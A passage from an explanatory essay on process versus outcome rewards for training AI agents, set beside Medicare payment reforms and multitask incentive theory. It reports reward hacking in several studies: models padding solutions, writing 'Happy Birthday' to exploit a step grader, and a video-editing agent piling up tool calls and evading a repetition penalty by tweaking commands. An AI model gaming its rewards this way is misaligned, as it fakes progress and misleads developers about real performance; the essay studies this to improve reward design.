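They also argued that process feedback removes an incentive to tamper. If users rate each action separately, an assistant gains nothing from an early action that makes the users easier to please later. But the incentive returns if later ratings count towards the earlier action, as they do under the formula that adds up all rewards from step t onwards. Uesato and colleagues avoided this in their own step-level training by treating each step as a separate episode, so a longer solution earned nothing extra. The model proposed 96 versions of the next step, the grader picked the best, and the process repeated.

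Step labels became available on a large scale in 2023, when Hunter Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that team had people annotate every reasoning step in a large set of solutions to produce a dataset called PRM800K. The step graders that followed succeeded mainly at choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, for example, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on PRM800K and had it choose among 1,024 answers from another model to each problem in MATH, a harder set of problems. A single answer was right 42.4 per cent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 per cent, and the grader's choice 62.6 per cent.

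Choosing among answers puts much less pressure on a grader than training does, because the model that writes the answers isn't trained on the grader's scores. Training against step graders was less successful. DeepSeek listed it among its unsuccessful attempts in developing its R1 reasoning model, and rewards for checked final answers became common in mathematics and programming. Human labels were also expensive, so several teams replaced them with automatic ones, for example by completing a solution many times from a given step and counting how often the answer was right. Yang and colleagues cite later work that found these labels were often worse than human ones and combined two automatic labelling methods to improve them.

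Interest in rewarding each step has since returned as tasks have grown longer. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents. They found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. They also warn that if the same assumptions about progress shape both the training signals and the tests, the tests may not reveal errors in the signals.

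### Adding scores up, or taking the lowest

The usual way to use step rewards is to add them up, and this makes padding profitable. Take three solutions to a problem, with a grader that scores each step between −1 and 1:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four steps | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| The same, after four remarks about the problem | 0.9 four times, then as above | 6.4 | 0.6 |
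| Six remarks, then a wrong step | 0.9 six times, then −0.5 | 4.9 | −0.5 |

If the step scores are added up, the padded solution scores more than twice as high as the plain one, and even the wrong solution outscores the plain one. Subtracting the usual total, b_t, doesn't help, because a padded solution exceeds that total until all the solutions are padded. If each solution is instead scored by its lowest-scoring step, padding gains nothing and the wrong solution comes last.

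Cheng and colleagues proposed training on the lowest score. If step w is the worst of n steps, then the return credited to step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one shares its score, and the steps after it get nothing. In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each reward by a weight before adding:

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

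A low reward gets a large weight. As the setting T approaches zero, the sum of the weighted rewards approaches the lowest reward, so the rest of the training program can stay as it is.

They tested both rules on about 8,000 competition problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. Adding the scores up made training collapse at around step 25. By step 80, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. The model had learned to write opening remarks about how to approach a problem, which the grader scored highly, without solving the problem. Taking the lowest score kept training stable for over 200 steps and brought the average to 49.3 per cent. Training on checked final answers alone brought it to 48.3 per cent, but took about three times as many training steps as the lowest-score rule to reach the same accuracy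 on one benchmark.

The lowest-score rule delayed gaming but did not end it. At around training step 270, the step rewards kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model was now writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the grader's design, since it scores each step without knowing whether anything follows. The rule may also contribute, by rewarding stinting as it removes the reward for padding. An additional step can reduce the lowest score but never raise it, so the safest reply is short and harmless.

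Counting steps is not enough to detect padding. With a different baseline, which happened to penalize solutions with more steps, the model learned to put everything into one enormous step. The doctors Clemens and Gottlieb studied responded similarly, providing more intensive services but hardly increasing the number of services.

A small number of checked answers helped a good deal. When Cheng and colleagues supplied final answers for 10 per cent of the problems and used the lowest-score rule, training stayed stable and the average rose to 53.3 per cent. Almost all of the gain over step rewards alone came from one of the five benchmarks, but the mixture also did best on two other models, by 2 and 3 percentage points. Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at the same point with or without checked answers. Checked answers also failed to keep training stable in a run with doubled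 step rewards. The model began to write long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check because they ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five steps.

Taking the lowest score suits mathematics better than it suits most agent tasks. One wrong line can ruin a proof, but an agent that opens the wrong file, notices and opens the right one has lost very little. Under the lowest-score rule, it gets no credit for recovering.

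### Step rewards for a video editor

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (October 2026) tested step rewards on much longer tasks, without adding the rewards up. They trained an agent to edit film trailers, and used 49 films and their released trailers to create four types of task. The agent chose the shots for part of a trailer, put given shots in order, trimmed them, or finished the sound and transitions. In the last type, Fine Cut, which was by far the longest, the agent had to pick lines of dialogue, place the music, decide how each shot would lead into the next and render the result.

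The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from six other films. Every training run had 50 updates of 16 tasks each. In the runs that used rewards, the agent attempted each task eight times. An attempt could last at most 100 turns. A turn is one response by the agent, which may include several tool calls, such as commands to view a clip or measure its sound.

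The three main versions of the training differed only in how they calculated the advantage of turn t in attempt i:

A_{i,t} = A_i^out + λ · A_{i,t}^proc

The first term is the number of standard deviations by which the attempt's final score was above or below the average for the same task. Automatic checks supplied that score for choosing and ordering shots. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplied part of it for trimming and all of it for Fine Cut. The second term compares the turn's process score with the scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each turn three times, giving +1, 0 or −1 each time.

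One version used outcomes only (λ = 0). Another kept λ at 0.5 throughout. A third kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero by update 30 and then trained on outcomes alone.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per task | Tool calls per task | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
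| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Decayed process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the agent made more than three times as many tool calls as with outcomes only, and ran out of turns or another allowance in 44 per cent of attempts. It often kept gathering evidence and never committed to a result. Its score for choosing shots fell to 0.482, below the untrained model's 0.657. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell.

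This looks a lot like overprovision. Each extra step was defensible by itself, as another scan might be, and the judge rewarded it whether or not the task still needed it. The growth was again in discretionary work, with the agent viewing 144 images per task, compared with 84 under outcome-only training, and reasoning at greater length. The harm was more direct than in Clemens and Gottlieb's data, where extra care mostly cost money, because the extra steps used up the allowance that the agent needed to finish.

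The judge's rules may explain the result. Adding up rewards cannot, since each turn was compared only with the same turn in other attempts. A turn earned +1 for new, relevant information, but an honest report that added no verified progress earned 0. Suppose that on turn 30, seven of eight attempts examine a new clip and earn +1, while the eighth reports that its edit is finished and earns 0. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.354, so the final turn gets a process term of about −2.47. With λ at 0.5, that subtracts 1.24 from its advantage. Even if the eighth attempt's result was one standard deviation better than average, giving an outcome term of +1, the total is negative. Training then makes the agent less likely to stop, even though stopping was right.

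The judge could also penalize repetition, but only if the agent issued exactly the same command and got matching output on three turns in a row, and there was evidence that the work was redundant. The agent could avoid the penalty by making a small change to the command.

Step rewards did help with Fine Cut. Even the fixed weight beat outcome-only training, and the decayed weight scored 0.293 against 0.201 for outcome-only training, a 45 per cent improvement. Zhao and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that an outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, which is less accurate when attempts mix good and bad turns. When their judge labelled the untrained model's turns, 17 per cent of those in Fine Cut were good and 36 per cent bad, compared with 43 to 55 per cent good and at most 12 per cent bad in the other three types.

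On the three shorter types, training with the decayed weight averaged 0.568 and outcome-only training 0.559, nearly a tie. The agent also kept some of the habits it had learned from the process rewards. It took 52 turns to put shots in order after decayed training, compared with 32 after outcome-only training. Decayed training led to somewhat higher scores for ordering shots, but slightly lower scores for choosing and trimming them.

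Zhao and colleagues also tried feedback on every token, in which the model learned to match a copy of itself that had extra information. When the copy had the reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, about the same as with no training. When the copy had a suggestion for each turn, the score fell to 0.044. These runs used one attempt per task instead of eight, so the comparison is uneven, but the results are still a reason not to assume that denser feedback is better.

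These results come from one small model and one kind of work. The four rounds of testing measure how much the results vary between tests, not between training runs, and the published settings list only one random seed. Only 26 of the test tasks were Fine Cut, and they were graded by a language model from the same family as the process judge, so the two could have similar biases. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. The rise in tool calls and unfinished attempts is too large to dismiss easily, but the size of the gain on Fine Cut is much less certain.

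### When step rewards are worth their cost

Step rewards cost more than outcome rewards because someone or something has to grade every step. Zhao and colleagues' judge read ten turns at a time and gave three opinions on each batch, so an 82-turn attempt required 27 judgments in addition to grading the final result. If a cheap and reliable check of the result exists and the agent succeeds fairly often, that money is probably better spent on more attempts. Uesato and colleagues similarly held that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest.

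The case for step rewards is strongest for long tasks where most attempts fail or mix good and bad steps. It is also strong when people will use the steps as well as the answer. A pupil learns little from a right answer with wrong reasoning, and a reader of a research summary needs to know which sources support it.

Even then, the grader has to distinguish useful steps from ones that only look diligent. It has to take into account what the agent had already established, and it should score finishing at the right moment at least as high as another round of checking. A developer can test this before training by adding unnecessary but reasonable-looking steps to good trajectories and checking whether the scores rise. If they do, the agent will probably learn to add such steps during training.

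The total reward also should not grow with the number of steps. Comparing alternatives for the same step or taking the lowest score prevents this, although the video-editing agent shows that a biased grader can still encourage padding. A penalty for each step discourages padding directly but may also discourage useful checks.

Finally, some of the reward should still depend on a checked result. Cheng and colleagues needed answers to only a tenth of their problems, and Zhao and colleagues got their best results by phasing out the step reward, though neither study establishes how to weight step and result rewards for other tasks. In both studies, the step reward kept rising while real performance fell. A developer who tracks step reward and real performance separately, along with the number of steps and the share of unfinished attempts, can stop a run before most of the steps are padding.

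## Rewarding the whole case: savings, learning and unmeasured quality

A hospital paid one price for a whole case gains nothing by adding unnecessary scans, and the same is true of unnecessary searches by an agent rewarded only for its final result. But these schemes also don't reward good work that doesn't affect the payment or the final check, so the quality of that work could fall. Health researchers have looked for this harm since the 1980s and have found some, though less than the incentives alone would lead one to expect.

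### Shorter stays after 1983

The research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, studied how Medicare's 1983 reform affected the quality of hospital care. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) explains that the team collected data on 16,758 Medicare patients from 300 hospitals in five states. Half were hospitalized in 1981 or 1982, before the reform, and half in 1985 or 1986, after it. Each had heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a broken hip or a stroke. These conditions kill many patients, so serious harm from the reform had a good chance of showing up in the death rates. The team adjusted the outcomes for how ill patients were on admission, and doctors also reviewed the care itself.

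In *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment*, Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990) analysed outcomes for 14,012 patients and found that hospital stays were 24 per cent shorter after the change. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1 to 12.6 per cent, but this overstates the improvement because patients who go home sooner have less time to die in hospital. Adjusted deaths within 30 days of admission fell by only 1.1 percentage points, and deaths within 180 days hardly changed, from 29.6 to 29.0 per cent. Care during the stay improved for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure, and did not change significantly for pneumonia and broken hips.

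The one clear deterioration was in patients' condition at discharge. The share who left unstable rose by 3 percentage points, a 22 per cent increase, and the number who went home unstable rose by 43 per cent. Of the patients who left unstable, 16 per cent died within 90 days, compared with 10 per cent of those who left stable.

These figures are compatible with the fall in overall deaths. If instability caused the whole six-point difference, three more unstable patients per hundred discharges would mean about two extra deaths per thousand, which a general improvement in care could easily outweigh. The true number is probably lower, since patients who left unstable were presumably sicker in other ways too.

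The before-and-after design can't show what would have happened without the reform, because Medicare changed its prices nationwide and left RAND no unaffected hospitals for comparison. Hospital care was already improving. If better treatment alone would have cut 30-day deaths by 2 points, the actual fall of 1.1 points would mean that the reform increased deaths.

Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990), in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment*, tried to separate the reform's effects from the general improvement in care by comparing different groups of patients and hospitals and by following changes over time. They concluded that the reform had not affected mortality but had made patients more likely to go home in unstable condition. The conclusion about unstable patients is more secure, because it runs against the general improvement and would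 be expected from shorter stays. Both conclusions rest on data from the first few years, before later cuts in Medicare payments could have had any effect.

### Joint replacements, with a control group

Medicare's bundle for joint replacements gives much better evidence, because Medicare randomly chose which metropolitan areas would get it. From April 2016, hospitals in those areas were responsible for nearly everything Medicare spent on a hip or knee replacement, from admission until 90 days after discharge. Medicare still paid each provider as usual. Once a year it compared a hospital's average spending per episode with a target, and paid the hospital a bonus if spending was lower or, from 2017, charged it a penalty if spending was higher. Measures such as complication rates affected the size of the bonus or penalty.

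*Two-year evaluation of mandatory bundled payments for joint replacement* (Barnett, Wilcock and colleagues, 2019) compared 280,161 operations in 75 areas chosen for bundled payments with 377,278 in 121 control areas. Medicare had non-randomly dropped eight of the 75 areas before the program began. Barnett and colleagues kept those eight in the treatment group, which protects the comparison from bias but probably makes the effect of bundling look slightly smaller than it was.

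Payments to hospitals and other institutions fell by $812 (3.1 per cent) more per episode in the chosen areas than in the control areas. Nearly all of the difference came from care after the hospital stay. The share of patients who went on to a nursing or rehabilitation facility fell by an additional 2.5 percentage points, and those who did go stayed 1.7 fewer days. More patients instead went home with visits from a home health agency.

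The hospital stay itself shortened by only an additional 0.02 days. Medicare had paid one price for that stay since 1983, so hospitals already had a reason to keep it short. The bundle did change the care that hospitals had not been responsible for before.

Medicare kept little of the savings at first. Total spending, including doctors' fees, fell by $1,084 per episode, but Medicare paid hospitals $872 of that in bonuses. The remaining $212 was 0.7 per cent of the cost of an episode.

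Complications and deaths did not change measurably, and readmissions fell slightly. Barnett and colleagues suggest that hospitals identified patients who could safely go home, and note that it is often unclear who benefits from a stay in a nursing facility. But their insurance claims data did not include pain, satisfaction or how well patients could move. A patient who went home too early and walked badly for a year, but did not return to hospital, would look like a success in these data.

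The bundle also changed care that it did not cover. *Randomized trial shows healthcare payment reform has equal-sized spillover effects on patients* (Einav, 2020) reports that the reform affected patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, about as much as the patients it targeted. Hospitals apparently changed how they treated joint-replacement patients in general. An AI model trained on one set of tasks could likewise carry over what it learned to tasks that nobody scores.

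Medicare's savings improved later. CMS's *Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Model Evaluation* (2025), carried out by an independent contractor, estimates that the bundle saved $112.7 million between October 2021 and the end of 2023. Hospitals changed their behaviour about as much as in earlier years, reducing spending by $975 per episode, but Medicare kept a larger share of the gain. Hospitals had once received large bonuses, but in 2023 they owed Medicare an average of $404 per episode. Medicare had been lowering its targets, which fell from $24,287 to $20,794 over the life of the bundle for the most common type of case.

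The savings came from planned operations and amounted to $1,172 per operation. For patients with a broken hip, the evaluation found no reduction in spending, because greater use of nursing facilities offset the savings from less use of rehabilitation hospitals. Hospital staff said in interviews that they had more control over the care of patients whose operations they could plan. Rates of complications, readmissions, emergency visits and deaths changed about as much as in the control hospitals, but again these measures come from claims.

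### When the extra care was harmful

Dialysis shows more clearly what a single price can do for patients. Before 2011, Medicare paid dialysis clinics a fixed fee of about $128 for each session of cleaning a patient's blood, plus a separate fee for each dose of an injected drug. The most important drug was EPO, which treats the anaemia that nearly all dialysis patients have. At DaVita, the largest chain of clinics, EPO accounted for up to 40 per cent of profits.

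By the mid-2000s, trials had shown that high doses could cause heart attacks and deaths in some patients. The US drug regulator issued a warning in 2007, but clinics did not change their doses much. In 2011 Medicare began paying a single price for the drugs and the session together, so each dose became a cost to the clinic. The average monthly dose eventually fell to 49.4 per cent below its peak.

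In *The Effect of Bundled Payments on Provider Behavior and Patient Outcomes*, Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2022) compared how doses and health changed at low and high altitudes. People who live at high altitude need less EPO, so clinics near sea level had been using more of it, and the new price gave them more reason to cut back. Comparing patients on high and low doses would have been misleading, because doctors give more EPO to sicker patients. In the researchers' most cautious estimate, the reform cut doses by 9.6 per cent. This caused a 4.2 per cent fall in the death rate and a 3.5 per cent fall in hospital admissions for heart problems.

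It also caused a 13 per cent rise in blood transfusions. Transfusions also treat severe anaemia, but the new price did not cover them, so clinics saved money by using less of the drug while someone else paid for the transfusions. *Payment systems for dialysis and their effects*, a review of earlier research, includes a study that found some anaemia care moved from clinics to hospitals.

Clinics cut EPO doses by 26.1 per cent for the patients who benefited least from the drug, but by only 17.9 per cent for those who benefited most. Even so, transfusions and deaths rose slightly in the second group. The single price improved care on average but led clinics to undertreat some patients.

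Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Clinical Effectiveness in Practice* that in June 2011 the drug regulator told doctors to use the lowest dose that would avoid a transfusion. That advice could also have reduced doses most at low altitude, where they were highest, which makes it harder to say how much of the fall was due to payment. The timing favours payment, since doses had already begun to drop sharply in late 2010. The advice doesn't undermine the finding that the forgone doses had been harmful, because that finding depends on doses falling, whatever the cause. The effect on deaths is less settled. An earlier study that Eliason and colleagues cite found no significant change in deaths or heart attacks after the reform.

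Fee-for-service had encouraged extra heart care that did little measurable good, but in dialysis it encouraged care that killed people. Paying one price for the whole session removed that incentive. A developer whose agent does harm by doing too much, such as by editing files unrelated to the fault, has a similar reason to prefer an outcome reward. However, the final check has to detect the damage, or the reward won't discourage it.

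### DRGs outside the United States

For *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, Mahgoub, Aljaber and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published since 2010 that compared DRG payment with an alternative. Only six of the 1,248 records they found met their standards.

Hospital stays usually became shorter under payment per case. In England they shortened relative to those in Scotland, which had not adopted this payment method, and the gap grew over time. In 29 pilot hospitals in the Chinese city of Meishan, stays shortened by 0.56 per cent a month and costs fell by 1.23 per cent a month in the first two years, with no significant change in readmissions. Germany was the exception, as stays did not shorten systematically at the national level. Hospital activity there rose by about 20 per cent in a decade. A price per case gives hospitals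 a reason to treat more cases, an incentive that an AI agent in training doesn't have.

Another Chinese study examined low-value heart procedures, operations to restore blood flow that were unlikely to help the patient much. When DRG payment began, these fell by 9.78 per cent immediately and then by another 0.59 per cent each quarter. DRG systems commonly pay more for a case that includes a procedure, so this fall was not guaranteed. However, the study had no comparison group, and its data ended in December 2020, so the pandemic affected its last year.

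The evidence on quality is limited. In Beijing, deaths in hospital and readmissions fell, but so did the share of surgical patients and the average complexity of cases, so hospitals may have been treating easier patients. Mahgoub and colleagues had moderate confidence that DRG payment shortens stays, but very low confidence in any effect on readmissions.

### Medicare's next bundles

Medicare has judged the evidence good enough to make bundles compulsory for more hospitals. Its test, the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), began in January 2026. TEAM covers joint replacement, surgery for a broken hip or thigh, spinal fusion, heart bypass and major bowel surgery, and it holds hospitals responsible for spending until 30 days after discharge.

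The expected savings are small. Zhou and Ryan (2026), in *Simulating the Impact of the Transforming Episode Accountability Model*, used data from an earlier voluntary programme to simulate payments to 710 of the hospitals that have to take part. If spending falls by $500 per episode, Medicare saves $2.6 million in 2026 and $46.6 million in 2030, or about $66,000 per hospital in 2030. The 2026 figure is probably low partly because hospitals can choose a track with no penalties that year. The simulation assumes the $500 reduction, so it predicts how Medicare and hospitals would divide a saving, not whether hospitals will make one.

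In the voluntary programme, bonuses exceeded the reduction in spending, partly because hospitals chose the kinds of case they expected to do well on, which TEAM does not allow.

The nationwide bundle for hip, knee and ankle replacements, due in January 2028, keeps the 90-day period of the 2016 version. CMS (2026) says it is the first mandatory test of episode-based payment that the agency has expanded. Hospitals in TEAM or in Maryland may be exempt. CMS says the earlier bundle saved more than $100 million, but that figure comes from the later years. According to Becker's *10 years after CMS’ first mandatory bundled payment model, what did it*, the earlier bundle lost Medicare money over its first five years, largely because of hospitals that took part voluntarily.

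### Holmström and Milgrom's multitask result

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the source of the model that Wang and Huang adapted, Holmström and Milgrom worked out when a strong reward for one part of a job makes the whole job go worse. Suppose a worker divides her effort between two tasks, and her employer can measure the results of only the first. In their model the best bonus per unit of measured results can be written as

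α = (B₁ − k · B₂) / (1 + n)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the corresponding value for the unmeasured task. The number k is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The last term, n, is larger when the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

If the two kinds of effort are equally valuable and each extra hour on one takes an hour from the other, then B₁ = B₂, k = 1, and the best bonus is zero. The employer should pay a flat salary even if she can measure the first task perfectly, provided the worker will put in a reasonable effort without a bonus. If working on one task makes the other easier, k is negative, and the employer should pay a larger bonus than the measured results alone would justify.

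Take a worker with ten units of effort and suppose that the value of her work is the square root of the effort on the measured part plus the square root of the effort on the unmeasured part:

- An even split gives √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47.
- All effort on the measured part gives √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16.

A bonus that moves her from the first division to the second reduces the value by 29 per cent, but it appears to succeed because the measured part rises from 2.24 to 3.16.

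The outcome in the example improves if the worker cares about the unmeasured part or if the bonus makes her work harder. If she cares about the unmeasured part a tenth as much as the measured part, she gives it a little effort and the total value is 3.46. If she cares half as much, the total is 4.24. If the bonus instead raises her effort to 20 units, all on the measured part, the value is √20, or 4.47 again. So a reward that causes complete neglect of unmeasured quality can still leave total value unchanged if it doubles the effort.

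Hospitals after 1983 faced a version of this problem, since their price did not depend on how well patients did. Deaths did not rise, probably in part because doctors care about their patients. Another reason is that some kinds of quality have a negative k. An infection makes a stay longer and more expensive, so a hospital with a fixed price saves money by preventing it. The joint-replacement bundle extended this protection to readmissions, because hospitals now lost money on those too. It did not protect patients against pain or a stiff knee unless these led to more treatment within 90 days.

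Rewarding an AI agent for outcomes would probably have the same effect. Unrewarded qualities that help produce a good result would improve, while those that don't would be neglected or get worse.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for checking only answers

The best-known example of training on outcomes is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is old for the field, but DeepSeek described its training in unusual detail. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it any worked solutions. Simple programs supplied the reward. They checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right or whether code passed its tests, and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required place, but they did not score the reasoning itself.

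R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. Its solutions also became longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Training did not reward checking directly, but checking helps to get the right answer, so k was negative and rewarding answers also strengthened checking.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using process rewards. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels would not scale. Third, using a model to score steps leads to reward hacking, which requires retraining the grader and complicates the rest of training. DeepSeek also objected to using learned graders to score outcomes during training, so R1-Zero is stronger evidence for exact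 checks of results than for outcome rewards in general.

R1-Zero also did poorly on readability, a quality that doesn't help with the answer. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, sometimes within one solution. To train R1, DeepSeek began with several thousand readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered scores on reasoning tests, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred text they could read, a small example of the multitask tradeoff.

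### Learning from one score after hundreds of steps

A model answers a mathematics problem in one long response, while an agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the task. It finishes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, so nearly every batch of eight attempts contains both successes and failures. For a 500-step task, the success rate is 0.7 per cent. About 95 per cent of batches then contain no successes, and the agent learns nothing from them. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so their success rate usually falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but they face the same problem.

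Even when some attempts succeed, the algorithm has to discover which steps mattered. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie proved that, under certain conditions, this doesn't require far more data than learning from step rewards, as was usually assumed.

Suppose a maze has 20 junctions in a row. Each junction has two corridors, which meet again before the next, and each corridor adds a fixed number of points to a total that the explorer sees only at the end. If she chooses at random, she will rarely repeat any of the million or so routes, but she will take each corridor about half the time. After a few hundred runs, she can estimate what each corridor is worth by comparing the totals of runs that used it with those of runs that didn't.

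Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem generalizes this to learning from a fixed collection of attempts, assuming that the attempts cover the situations a good agent would meet and the actions it would take. Learning from outcomes then needs more data than learning from step rewards, but only by a factor that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps. They suggest that the gap seen in practice may come from the algorithms people use rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

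This offers a designer only limited reassurance, because a polynomial factor can be enormous. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, a 100-step task would need 10,000 times as much data. The coverage assumption is also demanding for a language-model agent, because its different trajectories seldom lead back to the same situation. An agent that has read a different file has a different history, and if the whole history counts as its situation, covering every situation is as hard as covering every trajectory. Models do treat similar histories alike, so a real agent probably falls somewhere between the maze and this worst case.

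They also proved a result for developers who can replay a task from the middle. These developers can estimate how much each step changes the chance of success and use that change as a step reward, which then comes entirely from outcomes. If an agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time before opening a certain file and 60 per cent of the time afterwards, opening it earns a reward of 0.2. An irrelevant search doesn't change the chance of success, so it earns nothing. However, each estimate requires many additional attempts.

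Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a cheaper way to divide up the credit. After a successful attempt, they show the model how the task ended and calculate how probable each of its actions looks in the light of that ending. They call the result for step t π_hind(a_t), and divide it by the average over the attempt:

ρ_t = π_hind(a_t) / average of π_hind over all steps

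The credit for a step is ρ_t times the final reward, discounted for how early the step came. If the four steps of a successful repair have values of 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.5, so the second step has a ratio of 0.4 and the others 1.2. Tan and colleagues scale this credit and add it to the ordinary outcome advantage. In successful attempts they ignore it where it would count against a step, so the second step, a detour, gets no bonus but still shares in the credit for success.

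They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on two standard sets of agent tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate was 73.8 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when every step got the same credit. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the success rate was 91.4 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised the 91.4 per cent to 96.9 per cent.

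Because of the multiplication, every step in an attempt that fails and scores zero gets zero credit, however diligent it looked. Unlike the video-editing agent's judge, this method can't reward an endless search for evidence if the film is never finished. But it doesn't help when every attempt fails, which is when a separate step grader is most useful.

### When outcomes teach a model to check steps

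Outcome rewards can also produce a step grader. Uesato and colleagues noticed in 2022 that a grader trained only on final answers seemed to learn to check the working. Fan, Cong and colleagues turned this into a training method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their model reads a finished solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not, regardless of the step labels.

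ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the score of a model with 4 billion weights from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. The best grader that other teams had trained with step labels scored 78.3, though it was 18 times as large.

Fan and colleagues also derived a condition for when this should work. Let D be whether the solution is correct, Y the correctness of each step, R what the model knows before it starts to reason, and Z its written reasoning. Then

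information in Z about Y ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the model's uncertainty about the verdict at first sight, and the second is the uncertainty corresponding to its final error rate. The third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain even if one knew exactly which steps were right.

Suppose a solution looks equally likely to be right or wrong at first sight, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model's verdicts are wrong 10 per cent of the time, which is 0.47 bits. In mathematics the steps nearly settle the result, so the last term might be 0.1. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the steps only loosely determine the result and the last term is 0.6, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about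 the steps.

Agents are often in the second situation, because an agent can take a wrong step and recover, or take only sensible steps and still fail. The gains on agent tasks were indeed smaller. The same model's success rate in finding the first wrong action rose from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent, and another model got slightly worse on one of the four sets of tasks. Another danger is that a model learns a shortcut. For example, if wrong solutions tend to be longer, it can learn to judge by length instead of by the steps.

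These experiments trained models to judge work rather than do it, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. Together with R1-Zero, they suggest that an outcome reward is enough when the agent succeeds fairly often, good steps usually lead to good results, and the final check covers everything the developer cares about. Mathematics with a known answer nearly meets all three conditions, but in most paid work the final check misses something the developer cares about.

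### Code that passes its tests

In software, the usual outcome reward requires only that the code pass the tests. The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts also want code that others can understand, that fits the rest of the project, and that comes with its own tests and documentation.

In August 2025, the evaluation group METR compared the two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. It gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was ready to merge as it stood. Typical faults were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. The study was small and the model is now far behind newer ones, but the results show how much tests can leave out.

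Newer benchmarks try to measure the rest. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades an AI-written change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison, so the best model there produces an acceptable change about half the time. The score doesn't separate changes that failed to work from those that worked but were badly written, so the share of unacceptable changes is an upper limit on the problem of unmeasured quality, not an estimate of it.

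Training on tests alone gives an agent no reward for writing documentation. It never strengthens the habit, and may weaken it if the same updates to the model that make code pass also make it messier. The badly written changes would count as stinting only if the developer penalized the agent for each step, since otherwise the agent gains nothing by leaving documentation out. Under such a penalty, documentation is one of the first things an agent can drop without failing a test.

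Like a new employee, a model may write unsuitable code because it doesn't know a project's customs, so low scores don't prove that outcome training is to blame. To find the cause, a developer could save copies of one model at several points as it is trained to pass tests, and have maintainers grade the code without knowing which copy wrote it. If the share of changes that pass keeps rising while the share of passing changes that maintainers would merge falls, the reward is probably crowding out quality. If both shares rise, clean code is helping the agent pass, and the developer can rely more on the outcome reward.

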